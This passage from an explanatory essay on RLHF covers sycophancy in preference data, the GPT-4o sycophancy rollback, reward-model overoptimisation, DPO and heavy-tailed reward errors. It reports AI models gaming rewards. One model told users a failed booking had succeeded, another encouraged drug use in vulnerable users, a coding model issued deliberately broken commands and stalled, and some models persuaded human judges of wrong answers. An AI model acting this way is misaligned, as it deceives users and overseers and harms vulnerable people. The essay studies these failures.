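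Ouyang and colleagues describe InstructGPT as aligned to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the contractors and the researchers, and not to human values in general. They asked contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when collecting training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about". The same contractor could therefore follow the instructions both times and rank the same two answers in opposite orders.

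### Quick reactions and considered judgments

People often like being agreed with, so training on their preferences may reward sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users when it shouldn't. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for this effect in 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model estimated how each feature affected an answer's chance of being chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. The effects were modest, with no single feature changing the chance by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

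Agreeing with the user is often correct, which is one difficulty with this result. If a user writes that Canberra is the capital of Australia, a good answer agrees. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader on HH-RLHF and two other datasets to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each answer endorsed it. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which people chose the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they chose the less agreeable one.

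| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd-workers acting as users | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The preference for agreement is weak overall, and in HH-RLHF it is much stronger when the user was right. This weakens the claim that raters teach models to flatter. But Chatbot Arena's voters favoured validation most strongly on mistaken moral and interpersonal claims, where a person would most need an honest answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that even a dataset full of valid claims could teach a model that agreement is generally rewarded.

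Users' reactions during a conversation are further from considered judgment. Han, Chen and colleagues trained versions of a Meta chatbot to earn more heart reactions. They chose hearts because users who gave them more often on their first day were somewhat more likely to be active in the second week. The versions differed only in how much weight training gave to predicted hearts, while the weights for helpfulness and safety stayed fixed. In a live test, the moderate weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7 percent and the high weight by 28 percent.

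Scores for helpfulness and safety fell in both versions, although the moderate version lost little helpfulness. Users often give a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, and under strong training the model began to add farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Users rarely give hearts to refusals, so the signal also penalised appropriate refusals. A heart is much better evidence that someone enjoyed a message than that its advice was sound.

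OpenAI ran into a similar problem with a far larger audience. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI gave no experiment that isolates the thumbs signal, so its contribution is uncertain.

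OpenAI's automated tests looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. In a small live trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reactions, and later called that decision wrong. The live trial relied partly on thumbs and side-by-side preferences, so it was poorly suited to revealing a fault in that kind of feedback. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had warned six years earlier that it is "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same group of people whose judgments trained it, because the model has an incentive to exploit quirks of the labelling process.

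By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had seen enough of the model's behaviour to change its standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process, gave hands-on testing more influence, and decided that behaviour problems could block a release even when live trials went well. Most of these measures use slower human judgments to check faster ones.

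In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training could teach a model worse ways to win approval than flattery. They repeatedly trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on positive and negative feedback from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the user asked for a booking, but the booking tool failed. The user could not see the failure and tended to react badly to news of an error, so the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded.

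In another setting, which resembled therapy, some simulated users gave positive feedback when the model encouraged a harmful habit, such as drug use, and the model learned to encourage it. When only 2 percent of users were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to recognise them from hints in their background and behaved properly with everyone else. This makes the problem hard to find, because a reviewer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36 percent chance of seeing no vulnerable user.

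Adding safety data to the training reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, though it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Using AI judges to remove bad conversations worked better in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler manipulation. Williams and colleagues used simulated users and concede that some of the simulated reactions were unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn such strategies in training, but not how often this would happen with real people.

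Cursor's experience with real users is somewhat reassuring. Its model found two ways to game the reward, but Cursor's engineers noticed and changed the rewards. The model produced deliberately broken tool commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, because the system discarded those examples instead of penalising them. It also asked clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to hide from people who are trying to get work done. This is plausible for programmers, who soon find out whether their code runs, but someone who gets flattering advice about a relationship may not find out for years whether it was good.

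### Differences between people

Raters also disagree with one another. InstructGPT's contractors agreed on 72.6 percent of comparisons, where random choices would give 50 percent. *TaP* (2025), a framework for generating preference data, reports agreement that is not much higher, at close to 80 percent between human annotators on 300 samples.

Agreement of 72 percent can arise in different ways. If every pair has a better answer and each rater independently picks it 83 percent of the time, two raters agree on 0.83² + 0.17² ≈ 72 percent of pairs. Agreement is also 72 percent if all raters agree on 44 percent of the pairs and are evenly divided on the other 56 percent, since two raters would then agree on about half of the rest by chance (44 + 28 = 72).

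A majority vote can help to distinguish rater mistakes from evenly divided opinion. If raters make independent mistakes, the majority of three agrees with a fourth person about 78 percent of the time, but if opinion is evenly divided, voting leaves agreement at 72 percent. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that taking the majority of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 percent, so most disputed pairs in that task probably had a clear favourite.

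However, the arithmetic is the same if the other 17 percent made no mistake but wanted something different, in which case the vote overrules them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a compression problem, because RLHF reduces varied, context-dependent values to one number. Suppose 60 percent of writers want blunt criticism and 40 percent want encouragement. A reward model that learns from their pooled choices and cannot tell the writers apart will score bluntness higher, and training will push the language model to be blunt with everybody.

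InstructGPT's contractors had fairly similar tastes. Reward models trained on the choices of four-fifths of them predicted the choices of the remaining fifth with 69.6 percent accuracy, compared with 72.4 percent for contractors in the training group. But OpenAI had screened these people for the job, and over 96 percent of the data was in English. The table above better shows how much the choice of raters can matter. Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment differ by almost 26 points on mistaken moral claims, though they also used different prompts and instructions, not just different raters.

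One remedy is to tell the model about the user so that it doesn't have to treat everyone alike, but this can make sycophancy worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a user profile directly before a question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

### Work that people cannot check

Even a patient rater with ordinary tastes may be unable to tell which answer is right. Sharma and colleagues showed crowd-workers 266 misconceptions, each with one answer that explained the error and another that persuasively endorsed it. The workers, who had no internet access, usually chose the truthful answer, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. They did not hold the mistaken beliefs themselves, so a wish for validation cannot explain their choices.

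In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model can make people worse at judging its outputs. They trained small models on two tasks with known answers. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers paid 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the arguments. These judges had three minutes per argument and could consult the story. Ten engineering and computer-science students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each and the option to run their own tests. Both groups judged outputs from before and after the training.

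| Task and training reward | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model fitted to people's verdicts on similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Story questions, reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

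People approved the trained models' outputs more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points, but correctness barely changed. The models had learned to support wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence. Their incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less. The training reward for programs used no human judgments, but Wen and colleagues had designed it to imitate the simple tests people tend to write.

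A later check of the code casts doubt on the cause. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the training program cut the stories so short that about 86 to 88 percent of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models did not receive the stories. Neither the model nor its reward model could usually determine the right answer, so training mainly rewarded persuasiveness.

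Chandna and colleagues repeated the setting based on Chatbot Arena with full stories, a newer Llama model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, and the reward no longer climbed at the expense of correctness. When they cut the stories short again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward hacking did not return, so the newer model or the reasoning must explain part of the difference. They did not repeat the tests on people or retrain the models in the other two settings. They also found cut-off text in about a third of the prompts in the programming task.

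The human verdicts in the table are real measurements, but they are weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, where developers would try to give the grader the information it needs. They are more relevant to tasks that are too hard for the people judging them, where nobody can supply that information. Even before the training, people were wrong about 31 to 43 percent of the time. Wen and colleagues paid $1.50 to $3 for each verdict on a story question. At those rates, judging the 4.1 million answers in the earlier example would cost about $6 million to $12 million, and a large share of the verdicts would be wrong.

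AI assistance may let people judge harder work. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested one form of it in *Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers*, using the same collection of stories. Two models argued for opposite answers before people who could not read the story, and a program checked the models' quotations against the text. These judges chose correctly 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for people who had neither the story nor a debate. Making the debaters more persuasive helped judges find the truth, the reverse of what Wen and colleagues found. An important difference is that each debater has a reason to expose the other's misleading arguments.

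*LLM critics help catch LLM bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar benefit for code. People working with an AI critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. Wen and colleagues caution that most research on such assistance has not tested it on subtle, misleading errors. Debate also works best when a person can settle the dispute by checking something, such as a quotation, and this may not be possible for many disputes about advanced work.

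Assistance can improve each judgment, but a person still has to make it. If reading a debate takes ten minutes, judging all 4.1 million answers this way would take one person 341 working years.

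## What happens when a reward model's score is maximised?

A reward model can replace human raters in a closed loop, but Schaul expected it to be exploitable. Experiments since 2022 support that prediction, though they also show that a policy can improve a good deal before exploitation outweighs the gains.

### How a reward model stores preferences

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model by adding an output that gives a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and an answer y. Human comparisons contain no such numbers, only choices, so training needs a rule that connects the two. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

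P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two answers have equal scores, the model predicts that people will choose each half the time. If the scores differ by 1, it predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring answer 73 percent of the time, and if they differ by 2, 88 percent. Adding 5 to every score changes none of these predictions, so a high score means only that people are more likely to choose that answer over lower-scoring ones, not that the answer is good.

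The training loss for each comparison is −log P(the chosen answer). The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen answer one point above the other, and 1.31 if it scores the chosen answer one point below. This is the same kind of loss as in next-token prediction, with two possible outcomes instead of a whole vocabulary. It is lowest when the predicted percentages match people's actual choices. But most pairs get only one label, so the reward model has to estimate those percentages from choices between similar answers.

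### Reward and the KL penalty

The policy then trains to earn high scores. Most developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, π_ref, and so maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π‖π_ref)

Here π is the policy and β is the price of each nat of KL divergence. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Each answer's starting probability is multiplied by exp(reward/β), and Z(x) rescales the results to sum to one. This policy, π*, is the best one because the objective for each prompt can be rewritten as β log Z(x) − β × KL(π‖π*). Only the KL term depends on π, and it reaches its minimum, zero, when π = π*.

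A small β can exaggerate a majority preference even when the reward model's scores are accurate. In the previous section's example, 60 percent of writers wanted blunt criticism and 40 percent wanted encouragement. A reward model that predicts this split correctly scores blunt criticism 0.405 higher than encouragement. If the starting model is equally likely to give either kind of answer, the trained policy is blunt 60 percent of the time at β = 1 and 98 percent of the time at β = 0.1.

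Training amplifies errors in the same way. Suppose the starting model gives a certain bad answer once in 10,000 times. The reward model should score every answer 0, but it scores this one 10. At β = 1, the bad answer has a weight of 0.0001 × e¹⁰ = 2.20, and all the others have a combined weight of 0.9999, so its probability rises to 2.20/3.20, or about 69 percent. At β = 2, its weight is 0.0001 × e⁵ = 0.015, and its probability rises to only about 1.5 percent.

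A test on 1,000 ordinary answers from the starting model would probably miss this error, because there is a 90 percent chance that none of them would be the bad answer. But the training run in the previous section produced 4,096,000 answers. If the bad answer could occur on every prompt, it would appear about 410 times even if the policy never changed. Each time it appeared, training would make it more likely because of its score.

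As a rough rule, an answer with a starting probability of p becomes the most likely answer when its score advantage exceeds β × log(1/p). In this example log(1/p) is 9.2, so an advantage of 10 is enough at β = 1 but not at β = 2. The penalty holds back rare answers whether or not they are mistakes. If the rare answer had been excellent and deserved its 10-point advantage, its probability at β = 2 would still have been only 1.5 percent. This is a drawback for a loop meant to surpass its starting model.

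### The gold-model experiment

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true quality changes as a policy's reward rises. Human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of people. They scored 100,000 pairs of answers with this "gold" model and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the better one. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised the answers of a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

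One way they did this was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest proxy score. The model itself does not change, but the returned answers differ from its typical ones by

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This formula gives 1.4 nats for n = 10 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) cites a later proof that the formula is only an upper bound on the true KL. For example, if a model always writes the same answer, choosing among n copies changes nothing, so the true KL is zero.

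The other method was reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty. Under both methods the gold score first rose and then fell, even as the proxy score kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted these curves to the gold score:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, measured in standard deviations. The coefficient α describes the initial rise and β the later decline. (This β is unrelated to the price of KL in the training objective.)

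If α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the best-of-n curve is d − 0.2d². The gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 (a KL of 6.25) and returns to zero when d = 5 (a KL of 25). Reaching the peak would take about 1,400 samples per prompt, but returning to zero would take about 200 billion, so in practice nobody would lose the whole gain this way. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit, and in the experiment its KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

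Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning curve is less satisfactory near the start, where its slope is infinite.

These curves are averages over many prompts, and results for a single prompt can be erratic. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, a proxy with 12 million parameters selected "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples, it selected an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, but the gold score fell to −0.34. With 30,000 samples, it selected a pothole as the answer, and the gold score recovered to 0.55.

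As the proxies got larger, β fell smoothly and the gold score reached higher peaks. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, even large proxies did little better than chance. Four passes over the same data gave no better gold score than one, but a single pass over four times as much data gave a much better one.

Making the policy larger had less effect on overoptimisation. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with better answers and gained less from training than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same KL.

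The KL penalty helped less than the exact solution might suggest. It raised the proxy score at a given KL but did not measurably raise the gold score, so its effect was like stopping training early. A developer who knew where the gold score peaked could use the penalty to stay near that peak, but not to raise it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

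They also found that KL is a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, and more before overoptimisation began. When they plotted gold scores against proxy scores, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

Simple random error in the proxy cannot explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with a mean of zero and the same variance. An answer with a proxy score of 4 then has an expected gold score of 2, and one with a proxy score of 8 has an expected gold score of 4. Selecting answers with higher proxy scores therefore still raises the expected gold score, but only by half as much. For the gold score to fall, the proxy's errors must be worse among the answers it scores highest.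 Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to the policy's outputs moving away from the text the proxy was trained on.

The experiment treats the gold model's preferences as the truth, so it can't measure any gap between them and what people want. The gold and proxy models also share an architecture and may share some mistakes, in which case the curves understate the harm from maximising the proxy's score.

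### What later work has added

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which the true scores of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution. For any policy, they prove that

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

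Here σ is the standard deviation of the true scores, K is the KL divergence from the starting policy, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

When K is the smaller term, the bound grows with its square root, so doubling the possible gain takes four times the KL. This explains the shape of the early rise that Gao and colleagues measured. When K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy cannot raise the bound, because the comparisons contain too little information about which answers are best. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises the useful KL by only about log 10, or 2.3 nats, so a developer who does this should let the policy move only slightly further.

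Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak gold scores under best-of-n, compared with 99.0 percent for a curve in log M and 57.1 percent for a straight line in M. The first two results are too close to show which formula is right, but the square-root version fit significantly better for the larger proxies. The pattern also held when they added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels.

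This is good evidence that preference data has steeply diminishing returns, but only for selecting among answers a model has already written. Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy and, like Gao and colleagues, used no human judgments.

True quality under best-of-n can rise and then fall, but Wahi cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) in which it can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The outcome depends on how the proxy's errors relate to the answers that selection favours. If a proxy scored every answer 5 points too high, for example, best-of-n would still select the best one, because the ranking would not change.

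### Surface features that earn high scores

Reward models often overvalue features that usually accompany good answers, and the best-known example is length. If longer answers in the training comparisons tend to be more informative, a reward model may learn to reward length itself. Gao and colleagues report that in other experiments their optimised policies wrote very long answers even where people would have preferred short ones.

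Even a small bias can have this effect. Suppose a reward model adds half a point for every extra 100 words. A 400-word answer then scores one point more than an equally good 200-word answer, which corresponds to a mild 73 percent preference for the longer one. But at β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the longer answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

Wang and colleagues list an authoritative tone, inflated politeness and formatting among the other features that policies exploit. They argue that policies can produce these features more easily than better reasoning. An authoritative tone is probably the most harmful, because it makes errors harder to notice. Excess politeness, such as an unnecessary apology, mostly wastes the reader's time.

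In an early accident at OpenAI, researchers overoptimised a GPT model against a reward model for positive sentiment until its text ended up describing a wedding party whatever the prompt. The transition usually made sense, but at least once the model ended the story, inserted a section break and started an unrelated one about a wedding. The reward measured only how positive the text was, so the same subject could score highest after any prompt.

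OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a much subtler bias. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2 percent of the datasets it checked, this reward tended to score answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than other answers to the same problem. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins.

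The habit also spread beyond the setting in which OpenAI had rewarded it. During training, mentions of these creatures rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI later found many examples in the data used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, and explains that some of the model's own outputs can end up in such data, so the reward could influence a later model even after OpenAI removed it. OpenAI does not specify whether the reward came from human comparisons, so the case is evidence about learned or designed style rewards in general. The habit was also easier to investigate than a problem like unjustified confidence, because anyone can find it by searching for "goblin".

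### Training on preferences without a separate reward model

If the reward model is the weak point, one might try to remove it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, usually called DPO, that trains a policy directly on stored comparisons. It starts from the solution to the KL-penalised objective and rearranges it to give the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

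Both answers in a comparison respond to the same prompt, so the Z(x) term cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. The score gap between answers A and B becomes

β log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − β log(π(B)/π_ref(B))

DPO puts this gap into the Bradley–Terry loss and adjusts the policy to reduce that loss. Training needs no reinforcement learning and no new answers from the policy. But the policy has to represent preferences through its own probabilities. To represent a 73 percent preference for A at β = 0.1, it must raise the odds of A over B by a factor of 22,000, just as it would with a separate reward model that scored A 1 point above B.

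The original DPO paper asked whether a slight drop in performance during training was a form of overoptimisation. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that DPO does overoptimise. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same gap. They tried seven values of β for each method, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones.

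As β fell and the policies moved further from the starting model, their win rate rose and then declined. With weak penalties, most policies did best after seeing only a quarter of the training data. The reinforcement-learning curve from the gold-model experiment fitted these win rates well, although a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well. The smallest model overoptimised almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

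Length was again part of the problem, especially for the smallest model. Rafailov and colleagues tried a correction that discouraged long answers, but performance still declined at high KL, possibly by more than before, so the models must also have been exploiting other features.

The DPO loss depends only on the answers that appear in the comparisons, which are a tiny fraction of those a model could write. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. If the starting model gives A and B equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the trained policy does too. A policy that gives A and B 50 percent each therefore has the same loss as one that gives them 5 percent each and C 90 percent, even if C is nonsense.

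Rafailov and colleagues saw this in a small artificial task with a single comparison. All three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, and the probability of the two compared sequences fell. In ordinary RLHF, a reward model's mistakes about unfamiliar answers distort the policy's training. A DPO policy is its own reward model, so such mistakes directly change its output.

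### When errors have heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that in some cases no β, however high, can keep a rare error under control, contrary to what the earlier example suggests. The title refers to Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (quoted in the RLHF Book's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*).

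Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. The effect of maximising it depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. Suppose this probability is 1/t³ under the starting model, so that errors above 1,000 occur once in a billion answers. If a new policy produces them once in 1,000 answers and otherwise behaves as before, its average reward rises by at least about 1, while its KL divergence from the starting model is only 0.013 nats.

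Larger errors let the policy gain the same reward with a smaller KL. Errors above one million start with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Raising this to one in a million again adds at least about 1 to the average reward, but the KL is now less than 0.00003 nats. With ever larger errors, a policy can raise its average reward without limit while keeping the KL arbitrarily close to zero. Nearly all its answers are the same as before, so average quality is no better.

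If the probability of an error above t were e⁻ᵗ instead, each of these changes would require about 1 nat. The takeover rule from the earlier example shows the same difference. With p = e⁻ᵗ, an error of size t must exceed β × t to take over, which is impossible if β is above 1. If p = 1/t³, the error only has to exceed 3β × log t, which it does for any β once t is large enough.

The theorem assumes that true quality is not heavy-tailed. It also proves only that such policies exist, and training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary penalised training would more likely raise both reward and KL, which leaves room for quality to improve. They are more pessimistic about training that holds KL at a fixed target. Capping the reward would rule out the problem, but a cap can cause harm where extreme outcomes matter. If a trading system's rewards were capped, for instance, a huge loss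 would be penalised no more than a large one.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test of the larger model on random tokens was ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences that the larger model would score highly. The highest-scoring one was so improbable that using it in 1 percent of answers would add more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. A stronger search might find worse errors, but these tests found little sign of the catastrophic case.

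This makes the gold-model results harder to explain. Kwa and colleagues prove that reducing the penalty can raise quality without limit if error and quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit. But quality fell in the gold-model experiment. Their preferred explanation is that the errors are not independent of quality, because the features that earn an answer too high a score may also make it worse. For example, padding raises an answer's score when the reward model favours length, but makes the answer less useful.

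## Why do reward models fail on text unlike their training data?

A reward model usually learns from comparisons between answers that the starting policy wrote, but it then has to score whatever the policy writes later. Gao and colleagues blamed most of the fall in true quality on this distribution shift, since training had moved the policy's outputs away from the proxy's training text.

### Shift and exploitation

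Distribution shift can harm training even if nothing steers the policy towards the reward model's mistakes. Suppose a reward model picks the better of two short answers 90 percent of the time. The policy then learns to write long, multi-step answers, on which the reward model is right only 60 percent of the time and its mistakes are random. In every ten comparisons of short answers, nine push the policy the right way and one pushes it the wrong way, a net of eight. With long answers the net is six minus four, or two, so the training signal is a quarter as strong. If accuracy fell below 50 percent, training would make the answers worse.

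Training can exploit a scorer's errors even on familiar text. Wahi points out that these errors can already be large near the starting distribution, so training can concentrate probability on the overrated outputs there. If the starting policy gives an overrated answer one time in ten, a policy that gives it nine times in ten has a KL divergence of only 1.8 nats from the starting policy.

A self-improvement loop can't avoid distribution shift, because a policy can improve only by changing its answers. The bound that Aouad and colleagues derived gives the minimum shift. When true scores follow a normal distribution, a gain of one standard deviation takes at least 0.5 nats of KL divergence, and a gain of three takes at least 4.5. If the loop succeeds, the reward model also has to rank answers that are better than nearly all those in its training comparisons. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in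 Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) cites evidence that reward models are poorly calibrated among high-scoring answers.

### Rare faults and held-out tests

Developers usually test a reward model on examples held out from its training data. Such a test can easily miss a fault that affects one output in 10,000. A test of 5,000 outputs will contain only 0.5 faulty ones on average, and one faulty output lowers the measured accuracy by 0.02 percentage points. A tester would need about 30,000 outputs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the fault at least once.

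A larger test would still measure only how common the fault is in the tested text. After a week of training, the same fault might affect one in 100 of the policy's outputs.

Some rare faults are harmless, though. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyse policy-gradient training, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models. An output's contribution to the growth of its own probability is proportional to its current probability. An output that appears once in 10,000 samples therefore gets a thousandth of the push that an equally overrated output gets if it appears once in ten. They prove that, for a limited time, training on a proxy that is wrong only about sufficiently improbable outputs gives nearly the same policy as training on the true reward.

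The guarantee holds only for a limited training time, so it is reassuring for a short run but would not cover a self-improvement loop meant to continue indefinitely. In the simplest version of the bound, each extra unit of training time makes the permitted starting probability about 22,000 times smaller. The proof also uses a simplified policy with a single prompt.

### Low error does not guarantee a good policy

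Suppose true quality ranges from 0 to 1, and the best answer has a quality of 0.9. A reward model scores every answer correctly except one, which has a quality of 0 but gets a score of 1. If the starting policy gives this answer once in 10,000 times, the reward model's average error on that policy's answers is 0.0001. But the policy with the highest possible score from the reward model gives this answer every time.

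If the bad answer were a thousand times rarer, the average error would be a thousand times smaller, but the highest-scoring policy would be the same. So unlimited optimisation can produce a bad policy whenever the average error is above zero, however small it is.

Limiting how far the policy moves gives a partial guarantee. If no answer becomes more than 100 times as likely as at the start, the average error can grow at most 100-fold, from 0.0001 to 0.01. If answers can become 10,000 times as likely, the error can reach 1, the maximum. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves a related limit for methods that use a reward model to choose among a fixed model's answers. For any such method, there are cases in which the loss depends on the reward model's error and on how likely the fixed model is to produce the answers a better policy would give.

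More labels would eventually show that the answer is worthless, but some errors remain even with unlimited data. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) builds on earlier work, including that of Fluri and colleagues, that explains overoptimisation by distribution shift. It assumes that a reward model generally cannot represent human preferences exactly, so training finds the best approximation for the text in the data, which may be a poor one for other text.

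For example, suppose an answer's quality depends only on its length. It is 7 at 100 words, 12 at 200 and 15 at 300, peaks at 16 at 400, and falls to 0 at 800. The starting policy writes answers of 100 to 300 words, and the reward model can only fit a straight line. The line that best fits the first three points is off by at most 0.7 there, but it rises by 4 per 100 words, so it predicts a quality of 35 at 800 words. Another million labels on answers of 100 to 300 words would give the same line.

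### How well benchmarks predict training results

Developers could choose a reward model by its benchmark score and skip expensive training runs if test accuracy were a reliable guide. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested how reliable it is. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts on subjects such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. In most of it, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing would score 25 percent.

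They first used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers from a fixed language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT. Benchmark scores predicted the results well, with a correlation of 0.87. They then trained the same language model against 17 reward models using PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Before PPO, the language model averaged 54.1 on the tasks in the last column.

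| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 built from Tulu models, with matching training prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| 2 built from Tulu models, with different training prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| 3 built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| 3 deliberately poor ones | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

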